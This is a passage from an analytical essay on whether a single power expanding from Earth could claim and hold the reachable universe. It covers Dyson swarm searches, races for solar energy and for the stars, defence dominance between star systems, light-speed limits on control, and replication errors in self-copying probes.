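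Ivliev concludes from the lack of any known artefact that old civilisations probably never crossed the threshold within reach of Earth. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction of quiet probes, because quieter probes are more likely to go unnoticed, and Ivliev agrees that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped. Quiet expansion is a plausible policy for some civilisations, but it can explain the absence of visible expansion only if every expanding civilisation adopts it. As with universal restraint, one ambitious exception would be enough to make the expansion visible.

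### What the searches exclude

A loud civilisation should be detectable by its heat. A Dyson swarm has to get rid of the energy it collects, and at about room temperature it will glow in the infrared. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) looked for this glow around 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years and found that fewer than 2 in 100,000 could have a room-temperature swarm that captured 90 per cent of their light. The limits are weaker for partial swarms, which are easier to confuse with dust.

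In 2024 the same project examined five million stars and picked out seven candidates, all small red stars with unexplained infrared light. Astronomers have since explained most of them. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied the seven and three similar stars and found them to be ordinary, with no sign that they were young, which might have explained a disc of dust. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.

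Radio observations had already traced the infrared light of a third candidate to a background galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of contamination in two more and suggestive evidence in another. Of the original seven, only candidate F has no obvious background source. But the same archival check had found nothing obviously wrong with the two stars that the Webb telescope later explained, so failing to find a background source for F is only weak evidence that it has none. Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint, dusty galaxies could account for all seven.

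Searches for whole galaxies full of swarms have found nothing either. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, checked 19,617 galaxies. They calculated that at most about 1 in 6,200 could be turning starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's output into room-temperature heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this survey removed galaxies whose colours suggested rapid star formation or a feeding black hole, because a heavily industrialised galaxy might have the same colours.

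Their own search modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies in detail, and these explained each galaxy's light without a swarm. In a typical galaxy that had stopped forming stars, warm swarms could capture at most 0.3 per cent of the starlight. Part III of the same series (2015) could rule out only swarms that captured more than 85 per cent. The new sample is small, however, so up to 2.6 per cent of all galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

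These percentages are wrong if civilisations spread from one galaxy to the next, because the galaxies are then not separate tests. Most of Huang's galaxies lie within about 400 million light-years of Earth, so whether nearly all of them are filled or empty could depend on a single expanding power. The survey therefore rules out a loud civilisation nearby, but is much weaker evidence about the universe beyond.

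Cold swarms could also escape notice. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation trying to do as much computing as possible with limited energy would release its heat at very low temperatures, which existing searches have mostly missed. A civilisation that only launched probes might need a single star's output for a few thousand years, far too little to show up in a survey of galaxies.

### Where an expansion from Earth would end

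Another possibility is that other civilisations are expanding now but haven't reached us yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call such civilisations "grabby". They expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they hold.

The argument starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life requires several very unlikely steps in a row, the chance that a planet has completed them rises steeply with time. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can last many times longer than the Sun, so most civilisations ought to arise in the distant future, around such stars. Grabby civilisations would explain why humans appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no empty regions remain, so any civilisation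 that starts in an empty region must do so before then.

Expansion at close to the speed of light would explain why nobody has seen alien civilisations spreading. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expanded at 99 per cent of light speed, light from the start of its expansion would reach Earth only about ten million years before its probes. Few observers would live during that interval.

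In that case, a singleton from Earth could expand only until it met the others, perhaps after about a billion years. If it spread in all directions at half the speed of light until then, it would hold roughly half a million galaxies. At 80 per cent of light speed, it would hold about two million, which is still only about 0.01 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. The universe as a whole would be multipolar, even if a singleton controlled each domain.

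Kipping notes that other researchers have strongly criticised the model's assumption of several unlikely steps. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life, humans may not be early, and no deadline would be needed to explain our timing. Ivliev adds that aliens who expanded quietly could already be nearer than the model allows. The billion years is therefore a rough guess. The nearest rival could be much closer, or so far away that the expansion of space would stop Earth's probes before they met it.

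## Whether the first to expand could keep rivals out

The nearest rivals of a power expanding from Earth would probably come from Earth too. Even without a singleton to stop them from leaving, one power might pull ahead by starting first. If later starters couldn't undo that lead, it would be called a first-mover advantage.

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition into three contests: for Earth, for the Sun's energy and for the galaxy. Each takes place only if nobody has won the one before. He guesses, without using a model, that the contest for Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun's energy about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the galaxy.

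To show why the Sun matters more than the galaxy, Stone imagines two powers that want both. One sends a ship to Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there, and the other builds its swarm around the Sun. Without a swarm to launch it, the ship would probably take about a century to arrive. Meanwhile, the power that stayed behind could block the lasers driving the ship, or send faster ships of its own to thousands of stars. The argument is convincing as long as only one power controls the Sun's energy, but if several share it, they can all launch ships.

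### The race for the Sun's energy

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a swarm of solar collectors grows 680-fold every five years, or about 3.7-fold a year, because new collectors power further mining. The table shows what happens if two powers start with swarms of the same size at different times and build at that rate until together they collect all the sunlight.

| Head start | Leader's swarm compared with the follower's | Leader's final share |
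|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times as large | 53% |
| One year | 3.7 times | 79% |
| Two years | 14 times | 93% |
| Five years | 680 times | 99.9% |

If the two sides don't fight, a follower one year behind still gets a fifth of the Sun's output, and the solar system stays multipolar. Stone thinks the leader could use its extra energy to destroy the follower. Even a thousandth of a full swarm would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about two million times the sunlight that falls on Earth and 19 billion times the power humanity uses today. The leader would reach that point about five years before the swarm was complete, and could attack its rival with lasers or projectiles.

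Faster growth would make a short lead more valuable. One commenter on Stone's essay suggested that industry in space might double every month, so that a million-ton colony could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. At that rate, a one-year lead would make the leader 4,096 times as large as a rival. But the commenter set aside waste heat, which severely limits how fast anyone could take Mercury apart. If the leader reached that limit first, the rival could keep doubling and close much of the gap.

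Stone also considers what catching up would cost, using the example of a company or country that spends $500 million to start a swarm. After four years its collectors cover 80 times their original area, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match them. After five years they cover 150 times the original area, and the cost is $75 billion. A large state could afford either sum. But if the area grew another 150-fold over the next five years, the cost would be about $11 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. A rival with enough money could therefore catch up if it noticed the swarm within the first few years.

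Rivals would probably notice a project to build self-replicating probes. Stone is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could hide one, for instance by passing it off as asteroid mining, and doesn't think the secret would last. Another commenter compared the gap between today's space technology and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret.

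Rivals might not need to notice anything if they were already racing. The commenter who proposed monthly doubling argued that machines able to build a swarm could also expand industry on Earth, so everyone who had them would be growing as fast as possible, and waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone answered that a country could lag on Earth and still win in space if its rivals were too busy competing with one another to invest there. Davidson, who makes a similar argument about outgrowing the world, guessed that growth on Earth could produce a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needed to go into space.

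The strongest of these objections seems to be that rivals would not wait. By the table's figures, the leader needs a head start of at least two years to get nearly everything, and competing states would have strong reasons to prevent such a lead.

Sharing the Sun could also be unstable. Collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, so each power could take the other's light by building closer in. Stone expects a race inward until the collectors overheat or melt, which the power with the best design might win outright. A complete sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would need only a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, but a flat black sheet there would reach about 1,050 kelvin, compared with 530 at Mercury's distance. Such a race could hurt the first mover, because a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could shade its finished swarm unless the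 first mover used force to stop the work.

Surprise attacks by spacecraft would be difficult within the solar system. A commenter on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, a LessWrong post, points out that an approaching warship would be visible for days or months, much longer than a missile on Earth, and concludes that striking first would bring no advantage, at least with current technology. This argument doesn't cover lasers, which give no warning because nothing can outrun their light. A power with even a small part of a swarm could build very large lasers.

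No one is building a swarm in 2026, but companies have begun to test solar-powered industry in orbit. On 1 October, Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its AI chips (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Project Suncatcher is exploring whether AI could run in space on solar power, and its experiments will last a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). Stone also mentions that Elon Musk has discussed thousands of solar-powered AI satellites and that companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. Factories on Earth still have to build the satellites, so their number can't multiply in the way assumed in the table.

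### Keeping rivals on Earth

A power that had already left the planet could try to trap everyone else there, for example by leaving debris in low orbit, where fragments travel fast enough to wreck a spacecraft. With enough debris, collisions would create more fragments, which would cause more collisions, a runaway process called Kessler syndrome.

In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse estimates that a rocket leaving Earth today has about a one in two million chance of a collision that ends its mission. The risk is low mainly because the rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, while satellites stay there for years.

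Moorhouse then considers a severe accidental case in which the danger is 500,000 times greater. Each rocket would suffer 0.25 fatal collisions on average, so 78 per cent would get through. Sending 1.28 rockets for every one that arrived would make launches about 28 per cent more expensive, not counting the value of the lost cargo, but this wouldn't stop anyone from leaving Earth.

The model is rough, and much more debris than this would stop rockets with no better protection than today's. Moorhouse is more concerned about someone releasing debris deliberately, especially a power that already had a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and so had less need to launch. But even then, shielding could make launches very hard to block, and other states would probably see the preparations. Moorhouse concludes that debris alone is unlikely to prevent departure. The larger loss would be the satellites,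 some of which detect missile launches and monitor compliance with arms treaties.

Debris looks like a poor way for a weak first mover to turn a small lead into a monopoly on space. A power that wanted to confine its rivals would probably do better to control their launch sites or shoot down their rockets, but either would require it to be much stronger than them already.

### The race to the stars

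If several powers could launch, the next contest would be over who reached each star first. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, begins with two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. Each has a stock of matter, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and turns the rest into energy to launch them. If none of the energy is wasted, the probes' speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that makes 60 per cent of its matter into probes can launch them at 80 per cent of light speed. Suppose its rival had a year's head start in the swarm race and now has 3.7 times as much matter. The rival can build the same probes from only 16 per cent of its matter and launch them at 98.7 per cent of light speed. At a star 1,000 light-years away, the rival's probes arrive after 1,013 years and the other group's after 1,250. The rival can arrive first at every star, so it gets everything if each side can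 see what the other is doing.

The poorer group could send fewer but faster probes to a few good targets. If the richer group found out, it could speed up its own probes and reach those targets first, although it might have to give up some other targets for a while. The poorer group would therefore benefit from being secretive and unpredictable.

The richer group's advantage also shrinks if both can reach the highest speed that dust, radiation or braking allows. Both sets of probes would then arrive at almost the same time, and the outcome would depend on accidents along the way. Sandberg thinks this could lead groups to launch probes that would probably fail, as lottery tickets.

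Starting first isn't always an advantage either, because a later probe may be faster. If the first probe travels at speed v₁ and the second at v₂, the second wins the race to a target at distance L when its delay is less than

L/v₁ − L/v₂

The table applies this to a first probe that travels at 80 per cent of light speed. It ignores the expansion of space, so the last row is only approximate.

| Target | Longest delay if the second probe travels at 81% | Longest delay at 99% |
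|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 24 days | 1 year |
| Star 1,000 light-years away | 15 years | 240 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 39,000 years | 600,000 years |
| Galaxy a billion light-years away | 15 million years | 240 million years |

The first to launch would therefore have a good chance of getting the nearest stars, but distant galaxies would go to whoever had the fastest probes. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the limit on speed may give the first group through an area an enduring advantage. This is most plausible once everyone can travel at nearly the same top speed. Before that, probes that are even 1 per cent faster can overcome a head start of thousands of years.

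Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology had stopped improving. That would suit the richer group, which would then win, so a weaker group might try to launch early and in secret. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect before launching. The table suggests that they could reflect for quite a long time without losing much if they cared mainly about distant galaxies, provided the early starters didn't use the time to get stronger.

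But the early starters might well get stronger by settling nearby stars. Sandberg gives an example in which two groups race to a star 200 light-years away. The richer group travels at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group could manage only 55 per cent, which would take 361 years, so it first settles nearby stars and uses all their resources for one very fast launch. It can then arrive after 214 years. The method fails if the poorer group gathers resources for less than 7 years, because it won't have enough, or for more than 40, because the other group will be too far ahead.

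In this example, the gathered resources can be used immediately. But Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a new settlement would need about 40 years to put its star system to use, which would take up the whole period in which the method works. Over longer distances, a delay of a few decades would hardly matter. The richer group could also settle the same nearby stars first, and Sandberg calls failing to do so a major strategic mistake. The best plan for either side is therefore to settle the nearby stars quickly and launch for distant targets from there.

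A group fleeing a singleton could escape permanently if it got far enough away that the expansion of space kept its pursuers from ever reaching it. Sandberg notes that even a group slower than its pursuers can do this, but it may need an enormous head start. Suppose the group travels at 98 per cent of light speed, its pursuers travel at 99 per cent, and both re-accelerate along the way to maintain those speeds. If distances double every 12 billion years, the group needs a head start of about 180 million years. A singleton that let a group leave would therefore have plenty of time to decide to pursue it, although it might still have to fight when it caught up.

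### Taking a star from its owner

In Sandberg's races, whoever reaches a star first keeps it. He supposes that a losing defender could use up or scatter the resources the invader had come for, so the invader would have spent resources on an attack and gained nothing. This might not deter an invader that simply wanted the defender gone, and a defender might also hesitate to ruin its own home. Whether owners could keep their stars without such threats depends on defence dominance, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

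Distance favours the defender. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. It then waits another 100 years to learn whether they worked, by which time a surviving defender may have rebuilt. The defender can also use local material and the full output of its own star, while the attacker must use energy to accelerate its weapons. Bringing one kilogram to 90 per cent of light speed takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, even if no energy is wasted. Stone guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of the resources an attacker would, and thinks a twentieth is plausible.

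The defender may also get a warning, since light from the launch arrives before a slower weapon does. The table shows how long the warning would be if the defender saw the launch.

| Distance | Weapon at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,000 years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

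The strongest case for defence dominance comes from wars between galaxies, where defenders have the longest warning. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each side uses all the energy of its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker can choose from three kinds of weapon.

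- **Lasers** arrive without warning. If swarms across a whole galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet, enough to blow Earth apart in about two milliseconds. But the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the light would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not habitats that kept changing course at random.
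- **Projectiles** can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light, so the defender has time to respond. It needn't destroy them. If something pushed a projectile sideways at 20 centimetres a second while it was still a light-year away, it would miss a planet the size of Earth, unless it could correct its course.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down. Their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and they would arrive with no supplies except those they carried, against an enemy with the industry of a whole galaxy.

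Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that the attacker would use up far more resources than it could hope to gain. But to avoid being an easy target for lasers, the defender would first have to pull the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats. A Dyson swarm around an ordinary star stays in a predictable place, so a power that had only just settled a galaxy would still be vulnerable.

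The essayist Gwern argued in *Colder Wars* (2009) that attackers would have the advantage in space. He lists four features of nuclear war that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War. An attack could come from many places at once, it would be devastating, nobody could block it, and it would arrive with little warning. He thinks all four apply even more strongly there, since an attacker in space can approach from any direction and use asteroids or comets as weapons.

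His examples vary greatly in how practical they are. Halley's Comet has a mass of about 2 × 10¹⁴ kg, and bringing it to half the speed of light would take roughly two hours of the Sun's entire output, which an actor with a full swarm could supply. Triton, a large moon of Neptune and another of his examples, would take about 25,000 years of that output. A comet that simply fell towards Earth from 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun would need no such energy, but it would take about 46 years to arrive.

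Gwern also argues that deterrence could fail because a victim might not know whom to punish. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its fallout, but an attacker in space could use a comet from the victim's own system or steal one from a third party. A hidden retaliatory fleet would be useless, or worse, if it struck the wrong star. This seems a more serious problem than the size of the weapons. It would be worst where many powers lived close together, since each attack would have many suspects.

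Gwern also gives the case for the defenders. They can see attackers coming, dig deep underground and use oceans to absorb heat, while a spacecraft has little room for armour and struggles to get rid of heat. He thinks a network of telescopes linked to a huge laser would beat any plausible fleet. But an asteroid could carry its own lasers and would only have to survive until it hit. He says it is unclear who would win that exchange, and proceeds on the pessimistic assumption.

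The two analyses mostly describe different situations. Wiblin considers a defender that is old, spread out and millions of light-years from its enemy, protections that the first settlers of a nearby star would lack. Stone expects the first ships to arrive only a few years before their rivals, and thinks that fights between spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker. He suggests that the settlers might be vulnerable for about 20 years, until they had a basic swarm. An early arrival might therefore lose the star to a stronger group that came soon afterwards.

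Stone's ratio of one to five also protects a star only from attackers of roughly its own size. If defence takes a fifth of the resources that attack does, attackers with the combined resources of six stars can overwhelm a defender with one. Sandberg assumes about 0.004 star systems per cubic light-year, so a typical star would have six others within about seven light-years. Even a ratio of one to twenty wouldn't save a single independent star from a power that owned a hundred stars nearby. A singleton that held most of a galaxy could probably conquer a few independent systems within it, but two powers with half a galaxy each might be unable to conquer one another.

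In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why attacking to take a star could be worthwhile even if the attack used energy extremely inefficiently. A star releases its energy over billions of years. If taking one used a thousand years of another star's output and the winner kept it for a billion years, the winner would get back a million times the energy it used.

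An attacker would gain much less from taking a star if the defender could use it up quickly. Shulman suggests that defenders might put stars into black holes and extract most of the usable energy before an attacker could take over. They could use that energy to fight, leaving little to capture. This makes Sandberg's assumption more credible, but only if such technology is possible. Shulman said he didn't know whether stars would be worth attacking over millions of years.

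Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at "perhaps like 80%", reasoning that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they yield, unless an attacker uses far more. The commenter thought a major counterargument was that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge attacks. Owners would then have to settle for less efficient structures to defend themselves.

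That estimate covers only attempts to take resources, not attempts to destroy them. One way to destroy them would be to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter put the chance that anyone could cause this at around 40 per cent. The attacker would gain no territory, but armour would not protect the defender. So even if every owner could keep invaders out, a single reckless neighbour might still be able to destroy them all.

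Defenders seem likely to have the advantage between established powers in different galaxies. This is much less certain between neighbouring stars, especially in the first decades of settlement, when each side has little warning of an attack and few defences.

### Why the first division could be permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that defence dominance would preserve whatever division of the stars came first. A single power that had claimed them all could keep them indefinitely, and so could a thousand powers that had each claimed some. A multipolar world would then be just as permanent as a singleton, so defence dominance doesn't by itself favour a single owner.

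MacAskill considers several ways to divide the stars initially. If stars go to whoever reaches them first, the most powerful groups when settlement begins may permanently control nearly all resources. If governments auction the stars, the richest buyers could turn temporary wealth into permanent wealth. A carefully designed scheme could also go wrong if its principles were mistaken. Owners could later sell or give away their holdings, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

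A year's lead in the swarm race might give one power only 79 per cent of the Sun's energy. If that energy let it build faster probes, it could win nearly every star, and defence dominance would then make the result permanent. But if both powers reached the same top speed, the weaker one might secure a substantial share and keep it. Wiblin expects the main land grab to last a few million years, leaving a patchwork of galaxies, each belonging to whoever colonised it first.

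This makes Stone's near-zero weight for the galaxy look too low. He is probably right that no single power would win a contest among several that already shared the Sun, but the contest could still determine what each of them owned for billions of years.

If attackers had the advantage instead, early claims would be worth much less, and owners would have reason to strike before their rivals did. Suppose a first strike destroys its target nine times out of ten, and a power whose strike fails is destroyed in return. A power that strikes has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it waits, its chance is 1 − 0.9q, where q is the probability that its rival will ever attack. Waiting is safer only if q is below about 11 per cent. A power would find it very hard to be that confident about a rival for a century, let alone a million years.

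The only other solution would be a union that no member could leave, which might itself count as a singleton. A world of many independent powers is therefore unstable when attack is easier than defence, and it could end in conquest by one power, a union or widespread destruction.

Settlements could also be easy to capture when new and nearly impregnable a few centuries later. A power that wanted to control everything would then have to defeat its rivals while their settlements were still weak. The same change would limit its hold over its own colonies. If one stopped obeying after it had built a swarm and defences, the founder would find it as hard to capture as any other attacker would.

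## Whether one controller could hold together across light-years

If a founder couldn't recapture an established colony, colonies would have to obey without the threat of invasion from home. Whether that could work depends on what it means for one agency to control many stars.

"One controller" ordinarily means central command, in which a government or machine in one place collects reports, makes decisions and sends out orders. It is a singleton as long as its orders or fleets can reach every settlement in time to stop a revolt.

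Shared goals might also hold settlements together. If copies of the same mind ran every settlement and all wanted the same result, nobody would need to give orders. This resembles Bostrom's example in which all cultures converge on the same values, and it has the same weakness. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But each copy would want to rule, as Stalin did, so copies governing different stars might well become rivals. They would form a singleton only if they wanted the same outcome for the whole galaxy, regardless of who was in charge.

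Settlements under common rules can have different goals. Enforcers in each settlement, probably machines that arrived with the first probe, hold it to the same code as all the others. This could satisfy the first half of the definition if the code forbids secession and the enforcers are strong enough to prevent it. The second half, control over such things as the allocation of territory, is harder, because sooner or later two settlements will dispute something the code doesn't cover. Someone then has to settle the dispute and send the decision to the settlements involved.

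### What a centre could still decide

No message can travel faster than light, so even the nearest colony would wait more than eight years for an answer.

| Place | Distance | Time to get an answer | What a centre could usefully decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | Building plans and long-term policy, but not emergencies |
| Far side of the Milky Way | Up to 100,000 light-years | Up to 200,000 years | Which galaxies to aim for, how fast to use up the stars |
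| Andromeda | 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | Goals and rules chosen before launch, with rare amendments |

A centre could still broadcast its discoveries, since the signal only has to travel one way. It could also send conditional orders, such as what to do if aliens appeared, but it couldn't supervise anyone.

Suppose a settlement D light-years away rebels. The news takes D years to reach the centre, and a fleet at 80 per cent of light speed takes another 1.25D years to arrive, so the rebels have 2.25D years to prepare. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a new settlement would need about 40 years to put its star system to use. If the fleet has to arrive before then, the settlement can be at most about 18 light-years away. At Sandberg's assumed density of 0.004 star systems per cubic light-year, a centre could police roughly 95 star systems this way, in a galaxy of about 250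 billion stars.

A centre could also change its orders to probes already in flight, but it would have less time to reach faster probes. If a probe left for Andromeda at 80 per cent of light speed, a message sent up to 625,000 years later would reach it before it arrived. At 99 per cent, the centre would have only about 25,000 years to send the message.

In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, Heyl (2013) considers the extreme case of a ship that accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity until it has to slow down, then brakes at the same rate. If distances in the universe doubled during its outward journey, the crew would receive on the way only the messages sent from home in about the first three years. After that, they would have to live by whatever they had agreed before leaving.

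### Where replies stop

For distant galaxies, the expansion of space eventually cuts off contact. Heyl gives the limits as redshifts, the proportion by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. A ship could reach galaxies with a redshift of up to 1.7, but it could return, or report what it found, only from those below 0.65. A round trip to 90 per cent of the return limit would take about 36 billion years by clocks at home, but only about a century on board.

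*Twin Paradox in de Sitter Spacetime* (2010) considers trips to particular destinations. The expansion of the universe makes hardly any difference to a trip to Andromeda, or even to the quasar 3C 273, which is more than two billion light-years away. But a traveller to the much more distant galaxy 3C 324 could never come back.

The share of an empire that could ever answer its founder depends on how fast it expands. Measured in today's distances, light that leaves now can cover a total of 16.5 billion light-years, however long it travels. A probe that keeps up a fraction f of light speed uses D/f of that total to go a distance D, and its reply uses another D. The reply therefore gets home only if

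D < 16.5 billion × f/(1 + f)

The table applies this to the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts, and assumes that probes re-accelerate along the way.

| Speed | Galaxies the probes could reach | Galaxies that could send a reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.5 billion | 0.7 billion | 30% |
| 80% | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 17% |
| 99% | 19 billion | 2.5 billion | 13% |

Faster probes can settle more territory, but a smaller share of the settlements can ever send a signal back to the centre. Some of those that can't could still receive orders sent soon after launch, though the centre would never learn whether the orders were obeyed.

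A single reply would also give a controller little basis for governing a colony. The number of exchanges two places have left is 16.5 billion divided by twice the distance between them in light-years. The Virgo Cluster, about 50 million light-years away, could have about 165 exchanges with the Milky Way before contact ended, which fits Ord's estimate of hundreds between nearby groups of galaxies. A controller that wanted at least a hundred exchanges with every colony would have to keep them all within about 80 million light-years, a region containing very roughly 2,500 galaxies.

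By Bostrom's definition, regions that have lost all contact can't belong to one singleton, though "many singletons could co-exist" in them. But in an expanding order, the regions that different settlements could reach would overlap for billions of years. One settlement might be able to reach a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third could never affect each other. Whether the settlements still made up one order would depend on whether each kept the same goals or rules as its neighbours.

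The overlaps disappear after about 150 billion years, when Ord expects each group of galaxies to be isolated. A single order would by then have split into many, even if every part still followed the founder's plan exactly. Ord notes that isolation also has advantages. Before the groups are isolated, a war or a destructive ideology could spread between settlements, so they would have to keep their goals in harmony. Afterwards, a disaster in one group would stay there, and each group could have much more freedom to live as it liked.

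### Whether the copies would wear out

Shared goals and common rules both depend on copies that stay the same. Von Neumann's machine copies its own description perfectly, but real machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small defects could build up over generations of probes until copying stopped.

Kowald, who works on ageing, takes the idea from cells. Ribosomes make proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome can produce worse ones. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it does in healthy cells. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. This could happen in a probe even if its software stayed perfect, because the defects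 would be in the tools.

Kowald admits that nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to model them realistically, and instead offers a toy model in which each generation of probes works 5 per cent less well than the one before. As probes get worse, they take longer to build the next generation, and below 10 per cent of the original standard they can't build one.

| Generation | Share of original function | Time to build the next probe |
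|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 years |
| 3 | 86% | 560 years |
| 20 | 36% | 1,600 years |
| 40 | 13% | 15,000 years |
| 45 | Under 10% | Never |

If the stars are five light-years apart and probes travel at 1 per cent of light speed, the expansion takes 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100. It never gets beyond 225 light-years.

Any steady loss would eventually stop the probes in this model, so the important question is whether there would be one. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid it but doubts they would want to. Accuracy takes time, since it means more inspections and more rejected parts, and even people who lived for a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This is a reasonable guess about explorers but a poor one about a power that wants the whole reachable universe, especially if that power is a machine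 that doesn't die of old age.

Such a power could also avoid long chains of copies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly to their targets, so nearly every star is only two or three generations of replicators from home. Under Kowald's assumptions, a third-generation probe would work 86 per cent as well as the original.

But their count leaves out the copying after a probe arrives. If a 500-ton replicator and its descendants kept doubling until they weighed half as much as Mercury, the longest line of descent would be about 58 copies long, which is past Kowald's breaking point. The builders could shorten that line to six generations by having each machine make 1,000 others before it wore out.

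They could also stop defects from building up. A replicator builds from a stored description rather than by copying its own worn parts, so it can check each new part against the design. Its measuring tools could drift, but it could recalibrate them against the light from a known kind of atom, which has the same wavelengths at every star. As with ribosomes, this would work only if the checks removed defects faster than the tools introduced them.

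### Mutants and predators

Sagan and Newman feared a different failure, in which a copying error produces a probe that multiplies without limit. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that engineers could make any altered copy fail to start. A checksum, which is a number calculated from a file that almost always changes if the file does, might be enough. Computers already preserve data reliably in a similar situation. The charge that stores each bit in their main memory leaks away and must be restored many times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare.

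Wiley also compares probes with cells. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that, even without good engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe in the whole galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

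This comparison is much too reassuring, because one replication per star isn't enough to build a Dyson swarm. If the machines around each star weighed as much as half of Mercury, and only one 500-ton machine in a million could replicate, building swarms across the galaxy would take about three million times as many replications as a human body has cell divisions. The comparison would then suggest a very high risk, unless engineers made copying far more reliable than cell division. They probably could, but the argument has to depend on their error correction, not the number of stars.

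A mutant might also eat other probes, since a finished machine is a convenient source of refined parts. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this on a network of 500 stars. At each star, predators multiply by eating the original probes and die out without them. Both kinds travel to neighbouring stars. If conditions are the same at every star, the two populations rise and fall for a while and then settle, but if conditions vary between stars, they keep fluctuating. With Forgan's standard figures, a star that could support 20,000 original probes ends up with about 1,000 of them and 430 predators.

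Forgan asked whether predator probes could explain why nobody has seen any alien probes, and concluded that they couldn't, because too many of the original probes survive. The same result is bad for a singleton, because both its own probes and predators it didn't control would be everywhere.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, reach a worse result by changing one assumption. They let the mutant probes that prey on the originals live on raw materials as well, since a mutant without prey could presumably still mine asteroids. The mutants' numbers then no longer fall when the originals become scarce. Even if the mutation occurs only once, the originals die out, and the mutants replace them and spread through the galaxy. Later mutants may replace those in turn.

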